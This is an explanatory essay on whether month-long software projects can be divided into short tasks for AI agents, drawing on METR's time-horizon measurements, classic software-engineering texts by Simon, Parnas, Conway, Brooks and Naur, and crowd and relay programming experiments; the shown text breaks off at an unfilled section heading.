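# Whether Month-Long Software Projects Can Be Split into Short Tasks for AI Agents

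## What counts as a long task, and what the question is

An AI agent is an AI model that runs in a loop with tools. It reads files, writes code, runs programs and uses the results to determine its next step. Agents now finish many software tasks that would take a skilled person hours or days, but they are far less reliable on projects that would take that person a month, or roughly 160 to 170 working hours.

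How much that gap matters depends on whether month-long projects can be split into short tasks. Teams have long divided large programs among many programmers, few of whom understand the whole program. If a person or another agent can split a project into tasks of a few hours each and combine the results into a working program, agents could take over much software work well before any single agent can do a month's work alone. If design, integration (joining the parts) and the knowledge that builds up during a project are all hard to split up, agents will first have to get better at long tasks.

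A model's context window is the limit on how much text it can take into account at once. The instructions, files and error messages of a run all take up room in it, and long work fills it. One remedy is a fresh session, which is a new run with an empty conversation on the existing code. Anything learned in the earlier run is lost unless it is in the code or in written notes. Agents can also start other agents, called subagents. Each subagent begins with its own empty conversation and a brief for one piece of the work. The orchestrator is the person, program or agent that hands out the briefs and combines the results. Automated tests are small programs that run the code under development and check whether its output is right. They are an easy way to find out whether a piece works, but pieces that each pass their own tests may still fail when put together.

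### The time horizon

The usual measure of task length comes from METR, a research non-profit that evaluates AI systems. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) proposed the 50% time horizon, which is the time humans typically take on tasks that an AI model completes with a 50% success rate.

To measure it, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt each task against the clock and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, an average that a single very slow attempt distorts less than it would the ordinary one. Agents then attempt the same tasks several times each, and every attempt counts as a pass or a fail. Finally METR fits a curve for each agent. In a March note on its modelling choices, METR (2026) writes the curve as

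P(success) = σ(β · (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

Here t is the time the task takes a human, while h and β are fitted to the agent's record. The logistic function σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and σ is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. The slope β sets how fast the success rate falls as tasks get longer.

The same equation gives the horizon for any other success rate. At 80% it is h · (1/4)^(1/β), which for β = 1 is a quarter of the 50% horizon. Real slopes can be shallower. For Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from early 2026, METR estimated horizons of about 12 hours at 50% and a little over one hour at 80%, which implies a β of about 0.6. With that slope, the agent would still finish a 24-hour task about 40% of the time. The 80% horizon matters at least as much as the 50% horizon for splitting up a project, because most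 of the pieces have to work.

The logistic curve is based on the assumption that difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. The statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) relaxed this assumption in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and refitted METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models. Difficulty rose almost linearly over most of the range but was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore a much smaller step than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both multiply the horizon by ten. If the same holds for pieces of larger projects, which these tasks were not designed to test, splitting five-hour jobs into half-hour ones should make an agent much more reliable, and splitting them further should help little.

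METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which publishes the organisation's estimates, describes the time horizon as a measure of difficulty, not of how long an agent can run on its own, as people often assume. It adds that agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete. Success also varies among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that an agent has a 50% chance on every two-hour task. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

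The people METR timed have about five years of relevant experience on average, but they start each task without prior context and with the same instructions as the agent. METR compares them to a new hire or a freelance contractor, and thinks its figures probably overstate how long the equivalent work takes a professional who already has the context. The tasks are self-contained and precisely specified, and a program can score the result. Most paid software work is messier, and METR found that agents did worse on its messier tasks.

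A subagent that starts with a brief and an empty conversation is in much the same position as METR's contractor. If a project is split well, each piece might therefore look a lot like a METR task, and the horizon would be a fair guide to it. But a piece that makes sense only to somebody who sat through last week's design discussion would be a kind of work that the horizon has never measured.

### Where the measurements stand

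The version of the test that METR used for most of 2026 had no task longer than 30 hours, according to METR's March note, so a month of work is more than five times as long as the longest task. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* reported in January that the suite had grown from 170 tasks to 228, and that the number of tasks of eight hours or more had risen from 14 to 31. METR had successful human timings for only 5 of those 31, and the other lengths were estimates.

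Fitting a curve near such a ceiling is hard because finding the length at which an agent fails half the time requires tasks that it fails, and few of those were left for the best agents. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, gave the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's 12 hours as 5.3 to 66 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. Small decisions changed the estimate a lot. When METR left out the publicly available tasks, the figure dropped from just under 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because of a handful of machine-learning problems on which the model had done very well. Scoring the model as perfect on everything under 15 minutes, which is better than its real record, lowered the estimate to 9 hours because the curve could then fall more steeply. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to the chart on 8 May 2026, it warned that it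 considered values above 16 hours unreliable with that suite.

METR published its next measurement, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. The rest of the title says that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. The update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks with far longer estimated human times, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* puts the time horizon of recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about one working week, doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The one-week figure is rounded and second-hand, so it is useful for little more than the order of magnitude.

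The rate of growth is more certain than any single horizon. METR's original data showed a doubling about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and the January suite gave 131 days for models since 2023. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis including the uncertainty in the human times. The doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were more sensitive. Counting the failed human attempts raised them by 28 to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual variation between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

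The models did badly on the open-ended tasks in the November update. METR had them design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful, Newsroom America reports. Splitting a large project is also a design task, and its quality shows only later, when the pieces are combined. Skill at tasks that can be checked quickly and automatically may therefore be a poor guide to skill at splitting projects.

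### A thousand one-hour problems

METR defines a task as a coherent, self-contained unit of work that nobody can trivially split into independent pieces. It therefore treats a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task. It applies the same rule to hunting for a few hidden facts in a text of ten million words, since many people (or many parallel calls to a model) could each search part of it.

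The rule for measuring task length partly determines the answer. If a company has 167 unrelated bugs that each take an hour to fix, fixing them all takes a month of labour, but each task is only an hour long, and an agent with a one-day horizon should get through most of them. By contrast, a single fault in a large system that needs 167 hours of one person's attention is a month-long task. So agents could do a month's worth of work and still be unable to do month-long tasks, and two people who argue over these claims may not actually disagree.

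Most real projects fall somewhere between the bug list and the single fault, and how they are classified depends heavily on what "trivially" means. Suppose an experienced designer spends a week deciding how the parts of a billing system will exchange data, and several programmers can then write the parts separately. One could call this a month-long task, or a week-long task followed by a number of short ones. METR's definition doesn't settle which. Under the second description, a project's length isn't fixed, because it shrinks whenever somebody finds a better way to divide the work.

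METR's own example of a truly long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. People cannot work on these problems in parallel, because each one stays hidden until the previous one is fixed, so nobody can write its brief in advance. The person doing the work also builds up knowledge of failed attempts and discarded theories that a newcomer lacks. This need for history is less of an obstacle than the hidden order of the problems, since a careful debugger could write that knowledge down and hand it over, and one can test how much of it the handover would preserve.

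### Three kinds of splitting

Arguments about whether projects can be split often run together three arrangements that have little in common beyond the word.

In parallel splitting, several agents work at the same time on separate parts. METR's thousand problems are easy to split this way. For a real program, someone has to decide in advance how the parts will connect, and someone has to integrate them afterwards. Parallel splitting mostly saves calendar time, and the gain disappears where each step depends on the one before.

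A project can also be split into successive sessions, with each worker continuing from the code and notes the last one left. The steps can have a fixed order, so even the debugging job might be split this way, provided the notes contain what the next worker needs. Agents end up working like this even if nobody plans it, because their context windows fill up. The decomposed time horizon, a measure from spring 2026, is based on the same idea. It measures how short each person's turn in a human relay could be before the relay did no better than the AI.

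In the remaining arrangement, a human keeps the whole project in mind, chooses the structure, writes the briefs and judges the results, while agents carry out the work. A team like this can finish a month-long project with agents whose horizon is a few hours, but a person still does the long part of the job. A main author of the 2025 paper, writing later for METR about the limits of the method, described the same ambiguity, asking whether an AI with a three-year horizon would replace a human who gets regular feedback from a manager or one who works entirely alone. The author concluded that there was no right answer because METR's suite had no tasks with back-and-forth between agent and human.

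Success in one arrangement is weak evidence that the others would work. If a relay of agents finishes a program, that shows notes can carry the necessary knowledge from one agent to the next, but it doesn't show whether ten agents could have written the program in parallel. When agents succeed with a human planner, we learn that the execution can be split up, but we don't learn whether an agent could have made the plan.

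### Two answers and their dates

If projects can be split, the length that matters is that of the longest piece that can't usefully be split further. Dividing the work and joining the results count as pieces too. If the longest piece takes a day or so in a typical month-long project, agents can already handle tasks of that length, and automation is limited by cost, checking and the quality of the orchestration.

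If a month-long project can't be split, because something spans the entire month, perhaps the design or the slowly gathered knowledge of why the code is as it is, then automation has to wait for an agent whose own horizon is about 167 hours. The 2025 paper's trend line reached that horizon in 2030, but progress has since been faster. From a horizon of one 40-hour week, a month is about two doublings away, which takes seven or eight months at the recent pace and a little over a year at the older one.

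On those numbers, the dispute would soon matter little in practice, but they describe a 50% chance of success on tidy tasks, which few customers would accept. If β stayed near 0.6, an agent would need a 50% horizon of nearly 1,700 hours to have an 80% chance of finishing a month-long task. That is more than five doublings from a one-week horizon, which would take about a year and a half at the recent pace and three years at the older one.

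The date is probably later still for real projects. The tasks in METR's earlier suite were all self-contained, but METR points out that most months-long human work requires collaboration. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared estimates of METR-style horizons, derived from a composite index of benchmarks, with figures from OpenAI and Google on AI use inside the two companies. At 80% success, the derived horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of that gap may come from using derived horizons instead of METR's own measurements. But a factor of 33 is about five doublings. If even half of those doublings are real, the wait for a single agent that can carry out a month of ordinary software work grows by most of a year at the recent pace.

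## 1962 to 2021: How people divided software projects among many workers

Programmers and their managers were arguing over how to divide large programs decades before AI agents could do the work. The main positions come from five texts published between 1962 and 1985. Two explain why complex systems divide well and how to choose where to divide them, and the other three describe the drawbacks of division. Researchers later tested dividing work among people, with turns as short as ten minutes. All of this work concerns humans, who read slowly, forget, change jobs and dislike discarding their own work. Agents have different weaknesses, so some of the arguments apply to them better than others.

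### Two watchmakers

Many complex things consist of parts that themselves consist of smaller parts. Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, explained why with a story about two watchmakers. Hora and Tempus both make watches of about 1,000 parts, and customers keep phoning them. When Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to answer the phone, it falls to pieces and he has to start again. Hora joins ten parts into a stable subassembly, ten of these into a larger one, and ten of the larger ones into a watch. When he answers the phone, he loses only his work on the current subassembly.

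Suppose the chance of a call is p = 0.01 for each part added. Tempus then gets through a whole watch without a call with probability 0.99^1000, which is about 43 in a million. Hora has 111 assemblies to complete (100 small ones, 10 larger ones and the watch itself), and he gets through each with probability 0.99^10, or about 90%. The average number of parts a watchmaker has to place before he manages n in a row without a call is

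E(n) = ((1 − p)^(−n) − 1) / p.

For Tempus, E(1,000) is about 2.3 million. Hora needs 111 × E(10), or about 1,170, so Tempus takes roughly 2,000 times as long. Simon got 4,000 because his shortcut counts about five parts for each of Hora's attempts, even though nine in ten attempts reach all ten parts. He warned against taking the number seriously.

The gap depends heavily on how often the phone rings. If the chance of a call is one in a thousand per part, Tempus needs about 1,720 placements and Hora about 1,116, so Tempus does only about 50% more work. At one in ten thousand, Tempus is slightly ahead, with 1,052 to Hora's 1,111, because Hora's method requires 110 extra joins. For an agent, the equivalent of a phone call is a mistake or a full context window that spoils the run. Splitting helps a great deal when such failures are common over the length of the job, but adds work overall when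 they are rare. This benefit of splitting should therefore shrink as agents become more reliable.

Hora also starts with a design that divides neatly into tens, and his finished subassemblies always fit the watch. Software teams have to make the design first, and they often discover that a finished piece doesn't fit.

Simon applied the same idea to problem solving, where a recognisable partial result serves as a stable subassembly. In his example, a safe has ten dials with 100 settings each. Opening it by blind trial would take about fifty billion billion attempts on average, but if the safe is defective and each dial clicks at its correct setting, about 500 are enough. Automated tests give programmers a similar signal, though only for faults that somebody thought to test for. The method also depends on never having to reset a dial once it has clicked, whereas later work in a real project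 often reopens an earlier decision.

### Weak links between parts

How well a system divides depends on how strongly its parts affect one another. Simon called a system nearly decomposable when the interactions between its subsystems are weak, but not negligible, compared with those inside them. His example is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls, good insulation between the rooms and thin partitions between the cubicles in each room. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, the temperatures within each room even out in a few hours, while differences between rooms last for days.

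If a matrix lists the rate of heat flow between every pair of cubicles, with the cubicles of each room grouped together, all the large numbers fall into square blocks along the diagonal. Everything outside the blocks is zero or smaller than some small ε. In a system with such a matrix, each subsystem behaves almost independently of the others over a short time. Over a long time, it depends on them only in aggregate, so one thermometer per room is enough.

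A nearly decomposable program would have much the same advantages. A programmer could spend an afternoon inside one part and safely ignore the rest, although the parts' small effects on one another would add up over a month. By Simon's account, very few conceivable systems are nearly decomposable, but he thought the property was common in nature because hierarchies are the complex forms that have had time to evolve. Programs don't come about that way, and the links between their parts are weak only by design or luck. Weak links are a property of the program, so they should help a subagent as much as a person.

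### Choosing where to cut

Parnas (1972), in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, gave instructions for finding the weak links in a program, which Simon had not done. He developed them by dividing the same small program into modules in two different ways. He used "module" to mean a responsibility that a manager can assign to somebody, which isn't necessarily a separate piece of the running code.

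The program produces an index from a list of lines. It forms every "circular shift" of each line by repeatedly moving the first word to the end, so "the old mill" also gives "old mill the" and "mill the old". Then it prints all the shifts of all the lines in alphabetical order. A good programmer could write it in a week or two, but Parnas asked his readers to treat it as a large project.

The obvious way to divide the program is to follow its flowchart. One module reads the input, another makes the shifts, a third sorts them and a fourth prints them, with a small controller to run the others in turn. All four work directly on shared tables in memory, so the programmers writing them must know exactly how those tables are laid out. Parnas's alternative starts from a list of design decisions that are difficult or that are likely to change, and gives each module one decision to hide from the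 rest. For example, only the line-storage module handles how lines are stored in memory. The other modules call a function to get, say, the third character of the second word of line 40.

Parnas went through five decisions that a team might later want to change, and compared which modules somebody would have to rewrite.

| Decision that changes | Flowchart division | Division by hidden decisions |
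|---|---|---|
| Format of the input | One module | One module |
| Keeping all lines in memory | Every module | Line storage |
| Packing four characters into one machine word | Every module | Line storage |
| Keeping an index of the shifts instead of the shifts themselves | Shifting, sorting and printing | Shifting |
| Sorting the whole list once, in advance | Sorting and printing | Sorting |

The choice also affects how soon people can start working separately. With the flowchart division, the groups first have to design the shared tables together, which is a major part of the job. If each module hides its own decision, the groups need to agree on little more than the functions' names, inputs and outputs. The two finished programs could still be identical once assembled, so how well the project divides depends on the designer as well as on the program.

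Good ways to divide a program are hard to find, however. Parnas reported that in small experiments most programmers proposed roughly the flowchart division. He also found that his own specification of the shifting module was wrong to fix the order of the shifts, because no other module needed that order and fixing it ruled out some good implementations. His evidence was thin by today's standards. It consisted of the worked example, undergraduate class projects and a translator for a small programming language, and he called it a subjective judgment that his version is easier to understand.

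Hiding decisions inside modules partly benefits human readers, who can study one module at a time. An agent could keep a program as small as this index in its context window and rewrite all of it in minutes, so hiding decisions would help it little. It does help with large programs, because a subagent's brief also has to fit in a limited context window. And if five subagents are writing modules at the same time, a change to a table they share makes all five briefs wrong.

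### Teams and the systems they build

A team usually exists before anyone decides how to divide a project, and its structure may already have determined the division. Conway (1968), in *How Do Committees Invent?*, argued that organising a design team is itself a design decision, because it rules out every design that requires communication between people who have no way to talk to each other.

Conway's argument represents a system as a graph, with a point for each subsystem and a line between any two that communicate. Each point also corresponds to the group of people who designed that subsystem. If two subsystems communicate, their designers must have agreed on how, so there is also a line between the two groups, unless one group designed both. The system's graph therefore maps onto the organisation's with its lines intact (mathematicians call such a map a homomorphism). Conway's best-known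 example is a research organisation that had eight people to write two compilers, programs that translate a programming language for the machine. It assigned five people to the COBOL compiler and three to the ALGOL one. The resulting COBOL compiler ran in five phases and the ALGOL compiler in three.

This argument is rather weak as proof, and Conway admitted in a footnote that the claim might be trivial, depending on what counts as a meaningful negotiation. He later recalled that the *Harvard Business Review* rejected the paper because he had not proved his thesis. Brooks's book on software management gave the thesis its lasting name, "Conway's law". According to Wikipedia's *Conway's law*, later case studies gave it some support, including one by Nagappan, Murphy and Basili with Microsoft.

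The law makes dividing a project difficult because the first design is almost never the best. A team that finds a better design halfway through should reorganise to match it, but Conway gave several reasons why it won't. Giving up one's own creation is painful and expensive, and it looks bad. Managers gain prestige from large budgets, so they hire too many people, who then need something to do. Each manager can direct about seven subordinates at most.

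Most of these reasons are about humans. Subagents have no careers to protect, and an orchestrator can replace ten of them in seconds with ten others that have different briefs. But the graph argument also applies to subagents. If two subagents can't exchange messages, they can't agree on an interface, so the orchestrator has to specify it in their briefs before either has written any code and learned what the interface needs.

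### The price of communication

Conway mentioned in passing that the number of possible communication paths in an organisation is about half the square of its headcount. Brooks, who had managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, built on this in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) to explain why adding people to a project speeds it up less than one would expect. If a job can be divided but the parts affect each other, he wrote, the workers must also spend effort on training and communication. Each worker has to learn the technology, the goals, the strategy and the plan. Workers can't divide this learning among themselves, so the total grows in proportion to their number. He thought communication was the worse of the two. If each of n workers must coordinate with every other, there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs to coordinate.

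Sixteen workers have 16 × 15 / 2 = 120 communication paths between them. Suppose each path takes half an hour a week from each of the two people it connects. Everyone in a team of 16 then spends seven and a half hours of a 40-hour week on coordination. A team of n people has n × (40 − (n − 1)/2) hours a week left for other work. This total peaks at 820 hours with about 40 people, who spend almost half their time on coordination. Beyond that, each new person lowers the total, and a team of 81 would have no time left for other work.

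If one of the 16 acts as coordinator and everybody else talks only to that person, there are 15 paths. The coordinator still spends seven and a half hours a week on them, but the others spend only half an hour each. Most teams of agents work this way, with an orchestrator as the coordinator. This saves time but doesn't remove any dependencies between the pieces, so if the pieces written by two workers affect each other, the coordinator has to notice and tell both of them. A coordinator could do this easily under Parnas's kind of division, because most of the 120 pairs would have nothing to discuss, but would have to understand nearly everything if the project were divided badly.

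In a later summary of the book's claims, Brooks also estimated that designing, integrating and testing components as a coherent system takes three times as much effort as writing the same components separately. On that estimate, a 167-hour project contains about 56 hours of writing components and 111 hours of making them work as one system. Brooks described the factor as his own estimate, and modern tools may well have changed it. But if it's even roughly right, a plan that delegates only the components leaves the orchestrator with most of the month's work.

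The human part of this is mostly training. In his notes, Brooks cites an estimate by Vyssotsky of Bell Telephone Laboratories that a large project can add about 30% to its staff per year before the growth strains its informal structure. He also cites Corbató of MIT, who said that a long project must expect to replace and retrain 20% of its people each year. Agents can be added much faster, since a thousand copies can start at once and each can read a brief in seconds. But their turnover is also much higher, because a project that runs on fresh sessions replaces its entire staff every few hours. Whether a project can withstand that turnover depends on how much of the staff's knowledge is written down.

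### What documents leave out

Naur (1985), in *Programming as Theory Building*, thought that the real product of programming was the programmers' understanding of how the program deals with some part of the world, and that this understanding could never be written down. He considered the program text and its documentation by-products. He called the understanding a theory, in the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's sense. People who have a theory can do a thing well and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it.

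Programmers who have the theory of a program can say which aspect of the world each part of the text corresponds to and explain why that part is as it is. When somebody wants a change, they can also see which existing feature the new demand resembles, and so find the change that fits. Naur thought this last ability the most telling. He argued that recognising such a resemblance is like recognising a face or a tune, and cannot be reduced to written rules. He added that a theory has no natural division into parts and no natural order. If he was right, a theory would be hard to divide among workers.

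In one of his two cases, group A had written a good compiler, and group B wanted to extend it to a slightly larger language and move it to a different computer. Group B got the annotated program, extensive written discussion of the design, and personal advice from group A. Group B was highly motivated, yet in several major instances it proposed patches that would have ruined the compiler's structure, while group A immediately saw simple solutions within that structure. With group A's help, group B succeeded. Other programmers later took over group B's compiler without access to group A. About ten years later, the original structure was still visible, but the additions had made it useless.

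The other case is a system of about 200,000 lines for monitoring industrial production. The producer's fault-finding programmers had worked on it full time for years, starting at the design stage. They relied almost entirely on what they knew and on the annotated code, and couldn't think of any further documentation that would help them. Programmers who ran the system at particular sites had full documentation and guidance but regularly had problems that the producer's programmers could easily solve.

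Both cases are anecdotes, and group B's failure supports Naur less clearly than he thought. The compiler's documentation discussed at length the facilities that group B overlooked, so someone had written that knowledge down and group B had failed to use it. Naur could reply that documents can't teach programmers when a facility is relevant. But group B would have failed in the same way if it had read too little of the documentation, or had read it too long before needing it.

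Naur concluded that a program dies when the team that has its theory breaks up, even if the program still runs, and that reviving it from the documentation alone is "strictly impossible". A few lines later he softened this, saying that revival is costly and likely to produce a somewhat different theory. He advised discarding the old program text and letting the new team solve the problem from scratch, which he expected to cost no more than revival.

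On this view, an agent in a fresh session always works on a dead program, because it has the text and the notes but has had no contact with the people or earlier sessions that wrote them. Naur tied theories to human beings, but his argument was against written rules, and a language model doesn't work from a written list of criteria either. An agent may well form a theory in his sense during a session and lose it at the end. It can rebuild one much faster than group B could, because it can reread all the documentation before every change. Rewriting from scratch is also far cheaper for agents than it was for a team in 1985. But rereading can't recover what nobody wrote down, such as a design the first team tried and dropped. How much that matters is an empirical question, and researchers have tried a few times to answer it for people.

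### Programming in microtasks

Newcomers to an open-source project often need days or weeks before they can contribute. *Microtask Programming*, by LaToza, Di Lecce and colleagues, proposed avoiding this delay by doing all the work through short, self-contained tasks that anyone could pick up. Their system, CrowdCode, is a web-based programming environment. According to George Mason University's description of the project, a worker logs in and sees a single function, its tests and one thing to do. *Microtasking Software Development*, from ISR, the research institute where the project began, gives the example of a worker who writes the signature of one function (its name, inputs and output), debugs a failed test for another, then returns to the first to edit a rough outline that other people have written in the meantime.

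Workers in such a system don't need to talk to each other, because the software coordinates their work. *Microtask programming*, the 2014 paper on CrowdCode, describes how the system keeps a graph of the dependencies between functions and other artifacts. When a worker changes an artifact, CrowdCode notifies those that depend on it and generates microtasks for any that need work. For instance, if a worker adds an input to a function, the functions that call it may need changing too. These messages follow the program's dependencies and replace Brooks's n(n − 1)/2 conversations between workers.

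The drawback was that mistakes passed from one worker to another. Aghayi's *Doctoral Thesis Proposal* points out that in systems that generate tasks automatically, contributors often lacked the feedback programmers normally get, such as syntax errors, missing references and failed tests. They could submit work containing these errors, which someone else then had to repair later with more effort. Existing methods had also produced only small prototypes or artifacts, far short of the whole programs people hoped to build from microtasks.

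*Crowdsourced Behavior-Driven Development* (Aghayi and LaToza, 2019) made each task larger. Under the earlier scheme, different people might outline a function, think of test cases for it and debug it. In the new scheme, one worker reads a function's description, picks one behaviour that is still missing, writes a test for it, writes the code and debugs it. In a shopping program, one such behaviour might be that an empty basket costs nothing. The change was meant to increase efficiency and reduce conflicts between contributors. In effect, the larger tasks removed several handoffs, and each ended at a point where one person could check the result.

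*Large-Scale Microtask Programming* (Aghayi, 2020) describes the method's later use in industry, in a project with the telecommunications company NTT where developers implemented and tested 8,000 lines of code in 14 functions. A programmer working alone would need to write about 380 lines a day to produce that much in a month of 21 working days, so the project was substantial. The developers needed time to understand the new way of working before they became productive, which is the training burden Brooks described. The tasks also start from descriptions of functions, so somebody has to decide what the functions are and describe them first, and the microtasks don't show how to divide up that work.

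These tasks were short largely because casual volunteers have little time and won't study a project for a week before their first contribution. Agents don't have these limits, so an orchestrator can choose whatever task length works best. The change from the original CrowdCode to its successor suggests that the smallest possible tasks don't. Missing feedback is a problem for agents too, but it is easy to fix because an agent can run the tests before handing over its work.

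### Ten minutes each

CrowdCode's software decided what the next worker should do, whereas workers at Ought, a non-profit research organisation, had to decide this themselves. Ought was studying what it called factored cognition, solving a hard problem by breaking it into small questions that different people answer separately. In a May 2018 talk, it described a tree of isolated workspaces. One person gets a question and perhaps 15 minutes, and can write notes, answer, or pass sub-questions to others, who see only those sub-questions. The purpose was AI safety. If nobody works long enough to build up unrecorded knowledge, every step of the reasoning is on record, and a model trained to imitate the steps would be easier to trust.

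People could in principle run any algorithm this way, so a failure would mean that short turns aren't enough to come up with the right algorithm. Ought acknowledged that this might happen with a problem from the middle of a mathematics textbook. A reader who has worked through the earlier chapters has concepts and habits that make the problem solvable, and it wasn't clear how people with 15 minutes each could solve it without them. This is close to Naur's objection, though Ought hoped to overcome it.

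Alongside the tree, Ought started a smaller project called Relay to see what strategies people would find without a fixed structure of questions and answers, according to its progress update of 31 December 2018. *Solving Math Problems by Relay*, by Goldhaber and Evans, reports that 103 volunteer programmers worked on puzzles from Project Euler, a website whose problems need both some mathematics and a working program, from September to November 2018. Each player had ten minutes with a shared document for notes and a shared code editor, and then a player who had never seen the problem took over. The relay ended when somebody computed the right answer, which the website could check. One of these players working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem.

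The players started 40 problems and solved four in a total of 48 hours of work, or 12 hours for each solved problem. That is at least eight times what a single person would need, but it isn't a fair measure of how long a relay takes, because 15 of the 40 problems had chains of five people or fewer and so got at most 50 minutes. Goldhaber and Evans had no proper comparison with people working alone, and their players had little practice. They concluded only that relay is probably less efficient for beginners on problems of this kind. Goldhaber, who led the project, later said that it had not settled much, since the failures could have come from the problems, the teams or the software.

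On one problem, players quickly built on each other's work and found the answer. On another, 13 attempts brought the relay to within 0.00000001 of the right number, but the problem still counted as unsolved. The longest relay involved 41 players and nearly seven hours of work. They made good progress, but nobody fixed a single wrong line of code because the program had become too large for anyone to find the error in ten minutes.

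One player recalled sometimes opening a ten-page document that listed everything people had tried, with no clear next step, and spending the whole ten minutes reading it. Players made the most progress when a predecessor had left them a self-contained job. In a problem about prime numbers, for example, the next player only had to write a fast test of whether a number is prime. Players also invented ways to help their successors. They labelled notes and struck out passages to show what was worth reading, and some spent their turns tidying the document instead of working on the problem.

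Much of this is due to how slowly people read. If a player needs eight minutes to catch up, a ten-minute turn contains two minutes of work and the relay is five times slower than one person. With hour-long turns, the same eight minutes make it only about 15% slower. Goldhaber and Evans tried only ten-minute turns, so their data don't show how the loss shrinks as turns get longer, which is the subject of the decomposed time horizon of 2026. An agent reads ten pages in seconds, so it should lose far less time catching up. Faster readers might also have found the wrong line, but any number of successors can miss a mistake that looks right if they assume the code they inherit is correct.

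Ought did not continue with Relay. By October 2019 it had also changed its main project from dividing up tasks to dividing up the evaluation of experts' work (Ought, 2019). More than 60 participants were together putting in over 150 hours a week. In January 2020, Ought (2020) described an experiment in which each participant saw a single step of an argument about a film review, without the review or the other steps. The participants could tell some valid arguments from invalid ones by picking out implausible steps. So people can divide at least some checking among reviewers who have very little context, as long as the error is visible within one step, which integration errors in software often are not.

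## 2025: A forecast from task length and the objection that projects are not bundles of tasks

In 2025, AI agents could finish software tasks of an hour or two, and METR forecast when they would be able to finish month-long ones. The forecast assumed that one agent would do the whole job, rather than several dividing it. Some critics expected agents to improve much faster than the trend as they approached month-long tasks. Others thought that a project includes work that no list of tasks covers.

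### From task lengths to a date

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) is a revised version of the paper that introduced the time horizon. It plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against the model's release date, fits a straight line, and extends that line to 167 hours.

The trend line is based on 170 tasks, ranging from picking out a shell script among four file names, which takes about three seconds, to jobs that take 30 hours. Skilled people made more than 800 timed attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. Horizons grew from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in 2025. They doubled every 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days.

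A month is 91 times as long as o3's horizon, or 6.5 doublings. At 207 days per doubling, that would take about 3.7 years from o3's release in April 2025, so models would reach a one-month horizon at the end of 2028. The paper's central estimate is later, mid-2029, because o3 was already above the fitted line, and its range is mid-2028 to mid-2031. Models from 2024 alone had a doubling time of 143 days. The trend across 2024 and 2025 put about half the probability in 2027 or even late 2026, but it was based on only seven models.

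The range covers only noise in the data. Kwa and colleagues wrote that most of their uncertainty came from possible changes in the trend and from the differences between their tasks and real work. The extrapolation also starts from short tasks. Most of the tasks used in the original calculation took contractors eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026).

One reason for choosing a month is that new employees often start to be useful after about that long, once they have learned how things work at the company. An AI with a one-month horizon could pick up context in the same way and then do jobs that require it. When a project is split into short tasks, an agent that starts with a brief and an empty conversation doesn't have that month to learn, so the brief has to supply the context.

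### What splitting would save

Suppose an agent has a horizon of 16 hours. A month is 10.4 times as long, which is about 3.4 doublings. Later agents would reach a one-month horizon in 24 months if the horizon doubles every seven months, or in 14 months if it doubles every four. If somebody could split a month-long project into pieces of 16 hours or less, the existing agent could start on it without that wait.

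More generally, if the longest piece takes s hours and horizons double every D months, splitting saves D · log₂(167/s) months. The last column of the table uses the 89-day doubling time that METR gave in January 2026 for models released since 2024.

| Longest piece | Doublings saved | At 7 months each | At 4 months each | At 89 days each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 4.4 | 31 months | 18 months | 13 months |
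| 16 hours | 3.4 | 24 months | 14 months | 10 months |
| 40 hours | 2.1 | 14 months | 8 months | 6 months |
| 80 hours | 1.1 | 7 months | 4 months | 3 months |

So splitting matters most if progress is slow. On the fastest trend, cutting a project into one-week pieces brings automation forward by only half a year.

The table also relies on the assumption that a 16-hour piece takes 16 hours for a worker who knows nothing else about the project. Kwa and colleagues found some evidence that it takes longer. They gave outside contractors a small set of coding tasks from METR's own work, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. Agents did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, and worse than the maintainers' times would. A piece that takes the maintainers two hours might therefore be a job of 10 to 36 hours for an agent in a fresh session.

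A factor of 5 is 2.3 doublings and a factor of 18 is 4.2, so the loss of context could cancel most or all of the 3.4 doublings saved. This estimate is probably too pessimistic for a carefully split project. The sample was small, and learning unfamiliar code takes up a much larger share of a small fix than of a two-day job. A good brief should help too. But the factor would have to fall a lot before splitting saved as much as the table shows.

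### The argument that the trend must steepen

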